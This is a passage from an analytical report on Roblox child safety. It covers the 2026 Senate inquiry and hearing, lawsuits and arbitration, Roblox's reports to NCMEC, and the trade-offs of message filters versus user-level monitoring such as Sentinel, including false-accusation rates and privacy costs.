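The Senate has begun its own investigation. In August 2026, Hawley and Durbin (2026), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's crime subcommittee, wrote to Roblox's chief executive, David Baszucki, citing news reports of arrests for grooming, kidnapping and rape, along with several lawsuits. Some of these records describe criminal charges and others civil claims, so they don't all establish the same facts. Taken together, they are strong evidence that adults have used Roblox to reach children and that some children have suffered severe harm, but much weaker evidence about the chat filter.

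One reason is that the contact often appears to have moved to another app. Several of the lawsuits that Hawley and Durbin cite name Discord as well as Roblox, and NCMEC calls Roblox a primary location where suspects "meet and recruit minors for abuse". If a groomer moves a child to another app after five messages, Roblox has only those five to judge. With the ratio used earlier, they would raise the probability that the sender is a groomer to 0.08%. The invitation to move may be the most revealing message Roblox receives, so there is good reason to set a low threshold for blocking it. But groomers can also exchange account names by voice, or the child may already have listed one in a profile.

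To show that a text filter failed, a case record would need to include what each person typed, what the other person saw, which version of the filter was running, and whether Sentinel or a moderator had flagged the adult. Families may win a lawsuit without any of this, for example by proving that Roblox misled parents or failed to check ages. Even a complete record of one failure would not show how often such failures happen. Conversations that the filter interrupted rarely appear in court, because families sue when something has gone badly wrong.

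Hawley and Durbin also emphasised that Roblox's reports to NCMEC had more than doubled in a year, to 65,381 in 2025. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or a greater willingness to report. Sentinel began running in late 2024, so better detection probably explains some of the increase, but the total can't show how much.

The subcommittee held its hearing on November 17, 2026, the first in Congress on Roblox's safety according to CBS News' *Hawley, Durbin introduce new bill ahead of first-ever congressional hearing*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Roblox and Online Gaming* (2026) lists four witnesses: two survivors, a lawyer from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and a law professor. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Survivors of sexual abuse told lawmakers about their experiences on Roblox* that they testified about how predators groom children on the platform.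 Survivors can explain how someone gained their trust, which a researcher might never learn from chat logs. They usually can't know which messages a filter checked or how many similar conversations it stopped. Roblox has that information, but none of the witnesses represented the company.

The senators could have filled part of this gap with their 12 written questions to Roblox, but they did not ask what share of harmful messages the filters catch or how many groomers Sentinel missed before someone reported them. They asked how many reports of child exploitation Roblox had received, what share a human had investigated and what share of the reported accounts it had banned. They also requested documents about whether Roblox applies its filters to chat systems that game developers build.

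Roblox wants to move many of the lawsuits out of court, using an arbitration clause in its terms of service. Hawley and Durbin have introduced a bill that would let families sue even if they had agreed to such a clause. Arbitration is usually private, but if the cases stay in court, judges may order Roblox to hand over message histories and internal tests, and some of these could become public at trial.

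### What it costs to monitor users

Systems that assess users instead of messages have to wait for evidence. With a ratio of 1.5 and independent messages, it takes 23 messages before a sender is more likely than not to be a groomer. An analyst then has to read the case, and by that time the child may have answered all of the sender's questions. Sentinel can therefore supplement a message filter but can't replace it, because it flags people after their messages have arrived.

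Monitoring also requires a platform to analyse the conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and to let strangers read some of them. In a system for children, many of those people are children. Federated learning can reduce this intrusion because each phone trains a copy of the model on its own messages and sends back only changes to the model. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* combines this with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the changes reveal little about any one person. But someone still has to label the grooming chats, and victims often trust their abuser and don't realise what is happening. The same study notes that alerting a guardian or social worker could reveal more cases but would intrude on the victim's privacy.

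A model needs more computation to read more of a conversation at once. A transformer that read a chat of 2,050 short messages at once would make about 1,600 times as many attention comparisons as one that read 512 tokens. Sentinel needs much less computation because it reduces each message to one score, but this loses much of the information about how one message changes the meaning of another.

Kaushik and Hasan suggest saving the slower models, possibly with human help, for users whose messages the filter has already masked many times. They also suggest sharing those users' records across games, so that someone blocked in one game would face stricter checks in the next. This would work well against persistent bullies, but less well against a patient groomer whose messages never trigger the filter.

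The most serious harm is false accusation. With 1 groomer in 10,000 users, a monitor that flagged 80% of groomers and 0.1% of everyone else would flag more than 12 innocent people for every groomer it caught. Errors also build up because the monitor runs continuously. If each innocent user had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag every week, about 5% would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the false flags would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as teenagers who flirt with each other or older players who help younger ones.

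Human review should clear most of them, but reviewers make mistakes too. After reviewing old reports with NCMEC, Roblox acknowledged that it had labelled some people as victims who may only have been bystanders in a chat. Wrongly labelling someone as a suspect would be far worse, since it could lead to a police investigation.

A platform can limit the damage by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. By the formula for thresholds, a 25% chance that someone is a groomer justifies a human review if missing a groomer is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary review, which it surely is. It would not justify telling the police, because three out of four such reports would accuse an innocent person. As an intermediate step, the platform could stop the user from contacting children they don't know while an analyst reads the conversation. This would prevent a groomer from sending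 the next message, though an innocent user would lose some chat for a few hours.
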